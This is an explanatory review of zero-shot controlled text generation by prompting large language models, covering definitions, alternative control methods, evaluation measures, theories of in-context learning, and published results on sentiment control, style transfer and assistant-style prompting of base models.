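# Zero-shot controlled text generation by priming large language models: what it means and what has been shown

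## What does it mean to control generated text by priming a model?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers in controlled text generation try to give the output a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone, plain words or a length under fifty words. They have retrained models and attached other programs that intervene while a model is writing. The method that takes the least work is to state the desired property in text given to the model, which is called priming or, more often, prompting. This added text, the prompt, becomes part of the model's context, which is the text from which it computes the next token. The prompt changes the output without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by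 training).

### A condition for which nobody trained the model

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output. A language model defines a distribution over outputs, one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the output should also have an attribute $c$, a property that can vary while the task stays the same. Ideally, we would sample from $p(y \mid x, c)$, but ordinary training does not supply that distribution. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) set out to solve this problem. *Attention Biasing and Context Augmentation for Zero-Shot Control of Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür, 2022) gives a looser aim that can be tested by experiment. Samples should on average show the attribute significantly more often after the intervention than before, even though the model was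 not trained on the condition $c$.

Priming replaces $c$ with words. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, write the primed output as $M(p_g \,\|\, x)$, where $M$ is the model and $p_g$ is a prompt for the goal $g$, added before the input $x$. The formula above still holds, with more text before the output, but it does not guarantee that the distribution given the prompt resembles the distribution given the attribute. If phrases like "a cheerful reply" often came before cheerful replies in the training text, the two distributions may be close, though only measurement can show how close.

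Control within a task means setting an attribute of the output while the model still does the job it was given. Suppose the task is to write a fitting reply to the chat message "I've started baking my own bread," and the attribute, which Hazarika and colleagues also tested, is that the reply contains a question. "Nothing beats a fresh loaf" does the task but lacks the attribute, while "Nothing beats a fresh loaf. Which flour do you use?" does the task and has the attribute. An instruction to translate the message into French would change the task itself. Under the definition in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), the output must both meet the requirements of the input and satisfy the constraint.

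The same method can be used to select a task and to control the style of the output. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the same name to respond to short codes placed before the text. Some codes specify a style of writing and others a task such as translation, but both kinds work in the same way. A model that translates or summarises on instruction shows that a prompt can select a task, but not that a prompt can also make the summary cheerful. In 2022, Hazarika and colleagues knew of no work that had tested such control zero-shot in tasks where the output must fit a given input.

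Some attributes can be checked more precisely than others. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates "soft" control of sentiment, style or topic from "hard" control of length, format or required words. A structural constraint is a hard requirement that a program can check by counting or matching. The question in the bread reply falls between soft and hard, because checking for a question mark is easy but deciding whether the question is good takes judgement.

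### Zero-shot, and two senses of "without fine-tuning"

The usual vocabulary for prompts comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete, while a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. For the bread chat, a few-shot prompt would list several remarks, each with a reply that includes a question. A zero-shot prompt would contain only an instruction to include a question in the reply. Ashok and Póczos used a typical zero-shot instruction for sentiment: "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment".

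Brown and colleagues warned in a footnote that "zero-shot" was already ambiguous. Some people used it for any method without gradient updates (the small corrections made to a model's weights during training), even when the prompt contained demonstrations. In the strict sense, a zero-shot method uses no worked examples of the desired output in the prompt and no training for the attribute being controlled.

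The primed model may be a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has also been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, selected dataset) to follow requests in general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built an instruction-tuned model called FLAN. They rephrased more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, with ten templates for each, and trained a base model with 137 billion weights on the mixture for 30,000 steps. To test FLAN on an unfamiliar kind of task, they trained a separate copy of the model without any datasets of that kind.

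"Without fine-tuning" can mean that a model has had no fine-tuning, as with the original GPT-3, or that it has been fine-tuned for other things but not for the attribute being tested. FLAN's zero-shot results fit the second, weaker sense, except that they test a type of task instead of an attribute. The results of Hazarika and colleagues also fit this sense, because they first trained a small model on human conversations so that it could reply, but never trained it to ask more questions.

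Most of the recent evidence meets only the weaker condition. Xu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of instruction-tuned Gemma 2. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) compared purpose-built systems with two prompted models, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMa2 70B Chat. Testing models like these is sensible if the aim is to learn what users will get, since people use models of this kind, but it is a poor test of what text prediction alone can do.

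The weaker condition is also hard to verify. Some of the FLAN templates for sentiment datasets reversed the task, so the model had to write a film review instead of labeling one. A model trained this way has had something close to practice at writing with a given sentiment, even though control was not the goal. Wei and colleagues could exclude whole families of tasks from training because they had assembled the mixture themselves. Outsiders who test a model without a full list of its training data cannot do the same, and instruction tuning probably included something relevant to an attribute as common as positive sentiment.

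### What the other methods change

The four main alternatives to priming intervene at different stages of the process. Keskar and colleagues intervened earliest, training CTRL from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text in which each passage was preceded by a code for its source, such as "Reviews" or "Horror". The model learned $p(x \mid c)$ directly, but only for the codes chosen before training.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) freezes the model and trains a short series of vectors that are placed before the input. These vectors act on the model as a prompt does but don't correspond to actual words. In the paper's preliminary tests, a plain instruction to summarise a table in one sentence worked with GPT-3 but failed with the smaller GPT-2 and BART. Learned prefixes are often called soft prompts, so they are easily confused with priming. They leave the model's weights unchanged, but the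 prefixes themselves must be trained on examples.

Decoding-time control steps in during generation and alters the probabilities of the next token. The idea is Bayes' rule. For a text $x$ and an attribute $a$,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(a \mid x)\, p(x)$$

so a language model, which gives $p(x)$, and a classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute, together yield the conditional distribution that training left out. In FUDGE, as Ashok and Póczos describe it, a classifier reads the unfinished text and estimates whether the finished version will have the attribute, and the method multiplies the language model's probabilities by that score. DExperts gets its score from two small models, one trained on text with the attribute and one on text that violates it, by dividing the first model's probability for a token by the second's. The Plug and Play method of Dathathri and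 colleagues (PPLM) goes further inside, using the classifier's gradients at every token to shift the language model's stored activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes its output.

Activation steering also changes activations, usually by adding a vector to them as the model runs. In the simplest version, the vector is the average activation on texts that have the attribute minus the average on texts that lack it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several advantages of steering: it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged, takes little computation to run and can be combined with a prompt.

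| Method | Labelled data | Gradients | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming with written text | None | None | Text in, text out |
| Control codes | Text tagged with each code | To train the whole model | All weights |
| Learned prefix | Examples of the desired output | To train the prefix | Weights for training, vector input for use |
| Decoding-time control | Usually, for a classifier or second model; a word list sometimes suffices | Usually to train the helper; in PPLM also at every token | Next-token probabilities; in PPLM, activations |
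| Activation steering | Usually texts with and without the attribute | Only if training sets the vector | Internal activations |

The last column explains much of priming's popularity. Li (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Zero-shot Prompt Design for In-context Learning*, points out that soft prompts become impractical once companies offer models as cloud services that take no vectors as input, and steering faces the same obstacle. However, priming lacks the strength setting that steering has. In PPLM, for example, a user can raise the strength by degrees, and a strength of zero gives back the original model. With a prompt, the user can only change the wording, such as from "cheerful" to "very cheerful", and see what happens.

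### How to judge whether control has worked

Control effectiveness is the share of outputs that have the requested attribute. When the attribute was asking a question, Hazarika and colleagues counted replies with a question mark. Measuring sentiment requires a classifier, and the choice of classifier can change which system scores best. Lorandi and Belz therefore run three classifiers with different designs and average the results. Even then, the text being scored may differ from the text the classifiers were trained on. Ashok and Póczos note that researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then apply them to text that reads like chat or news.

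A high share can also hide useless text. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues tried to get more questions from a chatbot by raising the probability of question words and question marks. When they raised it too far, the chatbot produced "What???????", which would pass a test for question marks. A second measure, fluency, therefore covers whether the language is correct and readable. But a fluent reply can still be a bad one. Before any control was applied, the same chatbot often asked "Do you have any pets?" whatever the other person had written. As a reply to "My grandfather died last month", that would be fluent and contain a question, but it would be awful. The third measure, relevance, is meant to catch such replies. Hazarika and colleagues had people rate relevance from 1 to 5, based on how appropriate the reply was to the conversation, whether or not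 its facts were right.

Several benchmarks combine the three into one score. Yang and colleagues rate concept expression ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$) from 0 to 2 each, and take the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $O = 0$ if any of the three is zero. "What???????" might get 2 for being a question and 0 for fluency, and so 0 overall, where an ordinary average could still award it something respectable. This is a real improvement, but the combined figure loses information. A reply that fully has the attribute and only half fits the conversation (2, 1, 2) scores 1.5. So does one that fits perfectly and only half has the attribute (1, 2, 2). Someone choosing between two prompts would want to know which of these they were getting, so the separate scores are worth reporting as well.

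A model can score well on all three measures and still fail in other ways. One that gave everyone the same upbeat sentence might do tolerably on all three, which is one reason Lorandi and Belz also measure diversity, as the proportion of word sequences that are unique. A prompt may also change attributes that the user did not ask to change, as when a request for cheerfulness makes the replies longer.

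### A shift in a distribution

A control method's effectiveness is hard to judge without knowing how often the attribute appears anyway. In an experiment by Hazarika and colleagues, 29.1% of replies contained a question without any control. Most attributes worth controlling already appear in some outputs, and control makes them more or less frequent.

Suppose a model replies to 100 messages and 40 of the replies are positive. Adding "Reply cheerfully" before the same messages raises that number to 75. This is a large effect, 35 percentage points, but one reply in four is still not positive. If each reply independently had a 75% chance of being positive, ten replies in a row would all be positive only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). The totals also don't show how the replies to individual messages changed. Between 35 and 60 messages may have gone from a non-positive reply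 to a positive one, with up to 25 going the other way.

The same 75% could also arise in two different ways. Perhaps every message has a 75% chance of getting a positive reply. Then a user who draws three replies will have at least one positive reply to choose from about 98% of the time ($1 - 0.25^3$). Or perhaps three-quarters of the messages always get a positive reply and the rest, such as complaints, never do. Drawing again would not help with those messages, so the user would need a different prompt or method. Telling the two cases apart requires sampling several replies to each message, because the overall percentage is the same in both.

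Whether a shift is good enough depends on the use. See and colleagues wanted only a shift. They set the share of replies in a whole dialogue that should contain a question, say 70%, without fixing which replies those would be. But if a web form rejects anything over fifty words, a 75% success rate at staying within the limit means that one in four submissions is rejected.

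## What did few-shot examples show about adapting a model to a task?

Prompting first drew researchers' interest as a way to choose a model's task. A system built for one task only has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, but a general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, where the task can be given in ordinary words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested this idea with GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. Web pages contain many tasks that people have done in passing, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a large enough model might learn these tasks just by getting better at predicting web pages. The team gathered about eight million pages through links that Reddit users had rated well and trained four models on them, the largest with 1.5 billion weights.

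To get GPT-2 to summarise a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it. People online often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a long post. GPT-2 then produced 100 tokens, and the researchers kept the first three sentences. They scored these with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The average score was 21.40 with "TL;DR:" and 15.03 without it, so a few characters had moved the model from continuing the article towards summarising it. But the summaries were poor. Three random sentences from the article scored 20.98, and its first three sentences scored 31.55. GPT-2 also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

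For translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. GPT-2 scored 11.5 into English and 5 into French on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. These scores were bad for the time but surprising for a model that had seen only about 10 megabytes of French. Model size made a large difference on a set of factual questions. The largest model answered 4.1% correctly, while the smallest did no better than a 1% baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of question.

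### GPT-3 with no examples, one and many

Brown and colleagues took the same approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and systematically varied the number of examples. They called this way of adapting to a task "in-context learning". Three of their tests are representative of the results.

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions, % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64 examples) |
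| LAMBADA: last word of a passage, % correct | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 (15 examples) |
| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 (64 examples) |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered without consulting documents, and even with no examples it beat the best model fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory, which scored 60.5%. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions. The smallest, with 125 million weights, got 4.2% of the questions right with no examples and 7.0% with 64. The version with 13 billion weights got 41.8% and 57.5%. Across all their tests, the benefit of examples often grew with model size. On TriviaQA it grew from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 16 in the 13-billion-weight model, then shrank to 7 in the full GPT-3, perhaps because the largest model could recognise a trivia question with fewer cues.

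The LAMBADA result is the most relevant to control. The test asks for the final word of a passage, but nothing in the passage marks the next word as the last, so a language model spreads its probability over words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____", each followed by an arrow and a single word. GPT-3 picked up the pattern after 15 examples. One example was worse than none at every model size, and for the smallest model even 15 examples cut accuracy by about 20 points. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the prompts with no examples used a different format. Still, much of what the examples supplied was the form of the answer (exactly one word), since GPT-3 could already predict the content.

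Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze got few-shot results from models much smaller than GPT-3, though Hazarika and colleagues point out that they did not do so zero-shot. Schick and Schütze's method also used gradient updates on the handful of examples, so it showed that a small model can make good use of little data, but not that it can adapt to a task from its context alone.

### Learning a task or locating one

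Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training. They thought this probably varied by task. Unscrambling words might be learned from the examples, but 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from, so the ability to translate must have come from training.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples mostly help locate a task the model has already learned. If so, a better-worded prompt might work as well with no examples. They tested this on French-to-English translation with a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion weights. Their prompt was the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon on the next line. This prompt scored 33.3 BLEU without examples, while their rerun of the original GPT-3 test format scored 27.9 with ten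 examples. Adding ten examples to their own prompt made almost no difference (33.4). Adding one lowered the score to 27.6, because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story instead of as a pattern to copy.

This is good evidence that the first zero-shot scores for GPT-3 were too low, but it comes from a single task. The rerun scored well below the original figures, possibly because OpenAI had changed its service, and the original score with 64 examples was 38.3, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell got. With a smaller model, the colon prompt scored 23.5, compared with 25.1 for ten examples in the original format. So examples had some use, but a few words could often replace them.

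### Inference over hidden tasks

A mathematical version of this idea came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all of it. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must work out from the earlier words which concept it is dealing with. A prompt sets off the same process. For a list of possible concepts $\theta$,

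$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is what the model would write for a given concept, and the second is how probable each concept is given the prompt. Examples work by changing the second factor.

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and that before any examples the model gives this task a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that each labelled review is ten times likelier under this task than under the alternatives. After three examples, Bayes' rule gives

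$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^3}{0.01 \times 10^3 + 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

The probability is 0.09 after one example, 0.50 after two and 0.99 after four. The added examples only give more evidence of which task is intended, and the model learns nothing about films or sentiment from them.

An instruction fits into the same calculation. If "Label the sentiment of this review" is a thousand times likelier to come before this task than before anything else, it provides as much evidence as three examples. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes instructions as direct observations of the hidden concept. Findings about examples are therefore relevant to zero-shot prompting.

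Real prompts are messier than this sum, because a list of examples doesn't read like ordinary text. Biographies don't usually jump from "Albert Einstein was German" to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues treat these jumps as noise. They prove that if each example carries more information about the right concept than the jumps obscure, the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process (a hidden Markov model) generated the training text, that the model has learned this process perfectly, and that the task in the prompt was among the concepts in training.

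They then checked the theory by training small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples stopped helping, and when the prompt used a concept from outside the training text, in-context learning failed. Models with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training text equally well, but the 16-layer model was better at using examples (85% correct against 81%). The theory doesn't explain this difference because it concerns only the training text.

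*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls this account a prominent theory, but *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two basic questions as open: how a model acquires the concepts from its training text, and how examples identify the right one.

### What happens when the examples are wrong

If examples only help a model to recognise a task, the answers in them may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets with six models, including GPT-3. They put 16 examples in each prompt and, in one condition, replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, and the prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no examples.

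Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences from news articles, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when models had to predict the label directly. Listing only the inputs or only the labels removed most or all of the examples' benefit. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The models had apparently already learned to connect praise with the word "positive" before they saw the prompt.

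This agrees with the idea of locating a task, but it is slightly harder to explain with the Bayesian version. A wrong label should count as evidence against sentiment labelling, so random labels should hurt performance considerably. A possible explanation is that the alternative tasks start with a tiny probability, because almost nobody writes reviews with reversed or shuffled labels. The model may therefore still infer ordinary sentiment labelling despite the errors.

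Later work showed limits to this finding. Min and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2022) found a substantial loss in classification when they reversed the labels, which makes sense if consistent errors point to a different task. The effect of random labels also varied widely around the average. On one dataset of financial news, they lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment in which GPT-3 had to learn the rule from the examples. Frieda Rong gave it an invented task in which, for instance, the correct label for a sport was "animal" and for a vegetable was "sport". GPT-3 learned the task almost perfectly. It would not have learned that rule from any website, although it may have combined familiar parts, such as the categories and the general operation of swapping labels. Recognizing the task seems to explain most of the benefit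 of examples on familiar tasks, while on unfamiliar ones the content of the examples matters much more.

Min and colleagues expected instructions to work like examples, by bringing out an ability the model already has. They cite a finding by Webson and Pavlick (2022) that irrelevant or misleading instructions did little harm to performance. This robustness seems useful for choosing a task, but it would be a serious problem for control, because a user who changes "formal" to "casual" needs the output to change too.

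### The order and choice of examples

Reordering the three examples in the calculation above would still give 0.91, because multiplication doesn't depend on order, but order does affect real models. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found large swings in GPT-3's accuracy when they rearranged the same examples, and Lu and colleagues (2021) devoted a paper to the problem. Xie and colleagues reproduced the effect in their artificial setting. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each set. Accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same set.

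The simple calculation leaves out the jumps between examples, which change with the order. It also assumes perfect inference, which a trained network only approximates. Either way, a single few-shot score depends partly on luck, and a difference of a few points between two prompts may disappear when the examples are shuffled. To reduce some of this variation, Min and colleagues averaged results over several random sets of examples for each dataset.

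*A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the choice of examples can also change a model's behaviour significantly, and that a bias towards frequent words can still affect the results. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as heavily dependent on the quality of the prompt, and treats why it works as an open question. Zero-shot prompts avoid problems with the order and choice of examples, but their results depend entirely on the wording of the instruction.

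### Why this left control within a task open

All these scores measure whether a model gave the right answer. A TriviaQA answer counts as correct if it gives the right name or date, however the model phrases it. In the experiments of Min and colleagues, the model chose from a short list of labels or options, so there was no tone or style to control. They left text generation for later, partly because the experiment is hard to adapt to it. It would need outputs that are wrong for their inputs but otherwise look exactly like correct ones.

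Translation involves free writing, but controlling the style successfully can lower the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. If the reference is "I would be grateful for your assistance" and a user asks for a casual version, "Could you give me a hand?" does what the user wanted but shares almost no words with the reference.

People were already trying to control how a model wrote as well as which task it did. Reynolds and McDonell discussed asking for a paragraph that a second-grader could understand, and writing a conversation between a teacher and a student to get patient, thorough explanations. They suspected that this scene would work better than directly asking the model to be thorough and point out mistakes, because the direct request might produce a comic dialogue in which the model always finds fault. These ideas were sensible and came from extensive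 use of GPT-3, but they reported scores only for translation. Brown and colleagues, writing about possible misuse by well-funded groups, passed on an assessment that methods for controlling the content of language models were "still at a very early stage".

Two years later, Hazarika and colleagues still knew of no zero-shot tests of control within a task. The earlier zero-shot methods they listed changed only surface features, such as sentence length or the variety of words, by adjusting how the model samples its tokens. They credited very large models like GPT-3 with zero-shot control, but their review of earlier work on prompting such models described prompts with worked examples of a task. They also explained why control might be difficult. The model is first trained to write fluent and relevant text, which leaves it less freedom to satisfy a later request for an attribute.

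The theory of hidden concepts allows for control within a task but does not guarantee it. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* notes, a concept can be a style as well as a task, so a prompt could provide evidence about both. But evidence about one may not help the model infer the other. Suppose a prompt makes the model almost certain to summarise, and 5% of the summaries in its training text are cheerful. If nothing in the prompt indicates tone, about 5% of the model's summaries will be cheerful, however accurate they are.

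Asking for a cheerful summary supplies the missing evidence about tone, but the combination may be rare. The web has many cheerful messages and many summaries of court rulings, but very few cheerful summaries of court rulings. The small models that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts absent from their training data. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some new combinations if it learned the parts, such as meaning and grammar, separately. To write a cheerful court summary, a model would have to separate tone from task in the same way, and scores on trivia, missing words or translation don't show whether it can.

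## Can a prompt alone set the attributes of text from a base model?

A base model may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the original GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which makes sense as a continuation because writing assignments often come in lists. The researchers had picked this prompt to illustrate the problem.

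Prompts for base models tend to describe the text that should come next and end where that text would begin. For example, a prompt might be "Here is a cheerful review:" rather than "Write a cheerful review".

### Film reviews with a chosen sentiment

Some of the best zero-shot figures come from *ZEROGEN* (2022), although Ye, Gao and colleagues were trying to train small sentiment classifiers without human-labelled data. They used the largest GPT-2, a base model, to write film reviews. A typical prompt was "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. They requested positive and negative reviews equally often and labelled each with the requested sentiment. Then they trained DistilBERT, a classifier with 66 million weights, on the generated reviews and tested it on real ones.

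The classifier's accuracy is indirect evidence of control. If the prompt had not affected what GPT-2 wrote, the labels would have been random and the classifier would have scored about 50%. With the prompt above, it scored 81.8% on reviews from the film site IMDb and 86.2% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. With a prompt modelled on CTRL's control codes, "Positive Movie Review:", it scored 60.9% and 67.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower because GPT-2's training data contained far more ordinary sentences than codes.

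That comparison puts the control code at a slight disadvantage, because it produced so few distinct reviews that the classifier had 10,000 to learn from instead of 100,000. Another prompt kept the code-like layout but described the task ("Task: Write a review for a good movie. Review:"). A classifier trained on its reviews scored 83.4% on IMDb, better than with the natural sentence, but only 78.9% on SST-2. Shortening the natural sentence to "The positive movie review is" lowered accuracy by 4 points on IMDb and 9 on SST-2.

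The accuracy of a classifier trained on generated reviews is also a poor measure of control, because it depends on how varied the reviews are as well as on whether their labels are correct. Ye and colleagues checked the labels separately, with a larger classifier trained on real reviews. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, 99.7% of its IMDb-style reviews had the requested sentiment, but they were so similar to one another that DistilBERT trained on them reached only 74.4% accuracy. When GPT-2 sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, 84.9% of the reviews had the requested sentiment, and DistilBERT reached 83.7%.

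With no examples, a base model wrote what the prompt described 84.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is direct evidence for the strict claim. Human judges accepted only 72% of the sampled reviews, compared with 92% of real ones, but they also required the text to be on topic.

A review of no particular film is an easy case, however, because it doesn't have to fit an input. GPT-2 did much worse when it had to write a question about a given passage with a given answer. With the same sampling method, an automatic check found only 14.6% of its questions correct. This tests a task more than an attribute, but Ye and colleagues blame the need to satisfy several conditions at once, and controlling an attribute within a task has the same difficulty.

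### Rewriting a sentence in another style

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in a different style while keeping its meaning. Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, tried it with Google's LaMDA (137 billion weights), using both the base model and a version trained further on conversations. Their zero-shot prompt contained a sentence in curly braces, followed by text introducing a rewrite "which is more positive".

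The base model sometimes produced text like "Here are more writing tips and tricks." To prevent this, Reif and colleagues put seven finished rewrites before the request, each showing a different change, such as making a sentence scarier, making a phrase more flowery or moving a scene to the circus. They called this "augmented zero-shot" prompting and compared it with prompting that used five examples of the change they wanted. The table gives the percentage of rewritten Yelp reviews that a classifier labeled as having the requested sentiment.

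| Prompt | Base LaMDA | LaMDA trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Seven examples of other changes, then the request | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| Five examples of the requested change | 83.2 | 94.3 |

The middle row counts as zero-shot for sentiment, under the definition used here, because none of the seven examples makes a sentence more positive or negative. The prompt is few-shot for rewriting but zero-shot for the attribute, which is useful for testing control within a task because the examples establish the task and only a description in words specifies the attribute. The zero-shot label doesn't fit every request that Reif and colleagues tried. They also asked for rewrites that included the word "balloon" or "park", and one of the seven examples demonstrates the same kind of change by inserting the word "snow".

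The ten-point gain on the base model may also be due partly to formatting, because Reif and colleagues gave a score of zero to any response without the curly braces, whatever its sentiment. In their human study, the request alone failed to produce a valid response 25.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the augmented prompt. That study used the version trained on conversations, so the failure rate for the base model may differ. Raters in the same study scored the rewrites almost as highly as human ones, for requests such as "more melodramatic" and "include a metaphor", but those ratings are weak evidence about base models for the same reason.

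The examples seem to have improved more than the layout. LaMDA returned sixteen rewrites of each sentence, and in another check Reif and colleagues kept only the one closest in wording to the original. The base model's accuracy then fell from 69.7% to 31.4% with the request alone, presumably because the closest rewrite was often nearly a copy. With the augmented prompt, it fell only from 79.6% to 65.0%. The examples seem to have helped the model change the sentiment while leaving most of the sentence alone.

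The choice of words also affected accuracy. In a separate comparison of augmented prompts on the base model, "more positive" and "more negative" gave 76.3% accuracy, while "happier" and "sadder" gave 62.6%. The same change lowered the conversational version's accuracy by only about 5 points. Reif and colleagues call the wordings comparable, but a gap of nearly 14 points between near-synonyms seems too large for that.

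Smaller base models can do some style transfer as well. *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) reports results from off-the-shelf models such as GPT-2, without fine-tuning. The method also ranks the candidates that a model produces, so the results are not due to the prompt alone.

### Sample conversations that set a manner

Researchers have also used prompts to set a base model's general behavior. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. They wrote fourteen conversations, totaling 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these before the input to base models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. This is few-shot prompting, because the conversations are examples of the desired behavior.

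The models continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored the continuations for toxicity. Toxicity rose with model size when the models were not given the conversations, but fell with model size when they were.

The prompt improved the larger models' harmlessness scores even though the assistant never refused a dangerous request in the example conversations, so the effect goes beyond imitation of the examples. As with the augmented prompts, the examples showed something close to the attribute but not the attribute itself. Askell and colleagues think that the models pick up a whole persona from the prompt, which fits the hidden-concept account of in-context learning. However, the harmlessness score is based on only about fifty items, and it measures which of two ready-made replies a model assigns a higher probability, not what the model would write.

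Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a much shorter prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in general terms, then gives three questions with carefully styled answers. These answers open warmly, list their points where that suits the question, and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5. The scores below are for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights.

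| Model and prompt | Engaging | Safe | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, layout only | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Base model, description and one example | 4.67 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Base model, description and three examples | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Chat version, no examples | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues call the first row "zero-shot", but its prompt only marks where the question ends and the answer begins. It contains no instruction to be engaging or safe, so the row is a baseline and not a test of control. In the row with one example, the safety score more than tripled. The example is about renewable energy, while the description includes an explicit request for harmless behaviour, so some of the gain may be zero-shot control by the description. Lin and colleagues did not test the description alone, so the example may have caused most of the gain.

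Lin and colleagues also argue that base models already contain most of what chat models do. They compared each token in a chat model's answers with the token the base model ranked first at that position, and the two matched at 77.7% of positions. The words that differed most were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". They conclude that chat training mainly teaches a style. But at every position the base model was given the chat model's answer up to that point, so the style was already in the context. The agreement shows that a base model can continue a style, which is easier than starting one on request.

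### Do the examples or the instructions do the work?

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and found larger gaps between prompted base models and their tuned versions. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 6.40 with URIAL, while its instruction-tuned version scored 8.74. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the released model scored 8.99. Most of the GPT-4 gap came from the follow-up questions. On the opening questions alone, the base model scored 7.96 and the released model 8.96.

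They also tested the written description separately from the examples, using the base model Mistral 7B. Adding the description made little difference to the MT-Bench score, whether the prompt had no examples or up to three. This is discouraging for zero-shot control, since the description is the part of the prompt that states what is wanted. However, MT-Bench measures general answer quality, so a description could change the tone or safety of the answers without changing the score.

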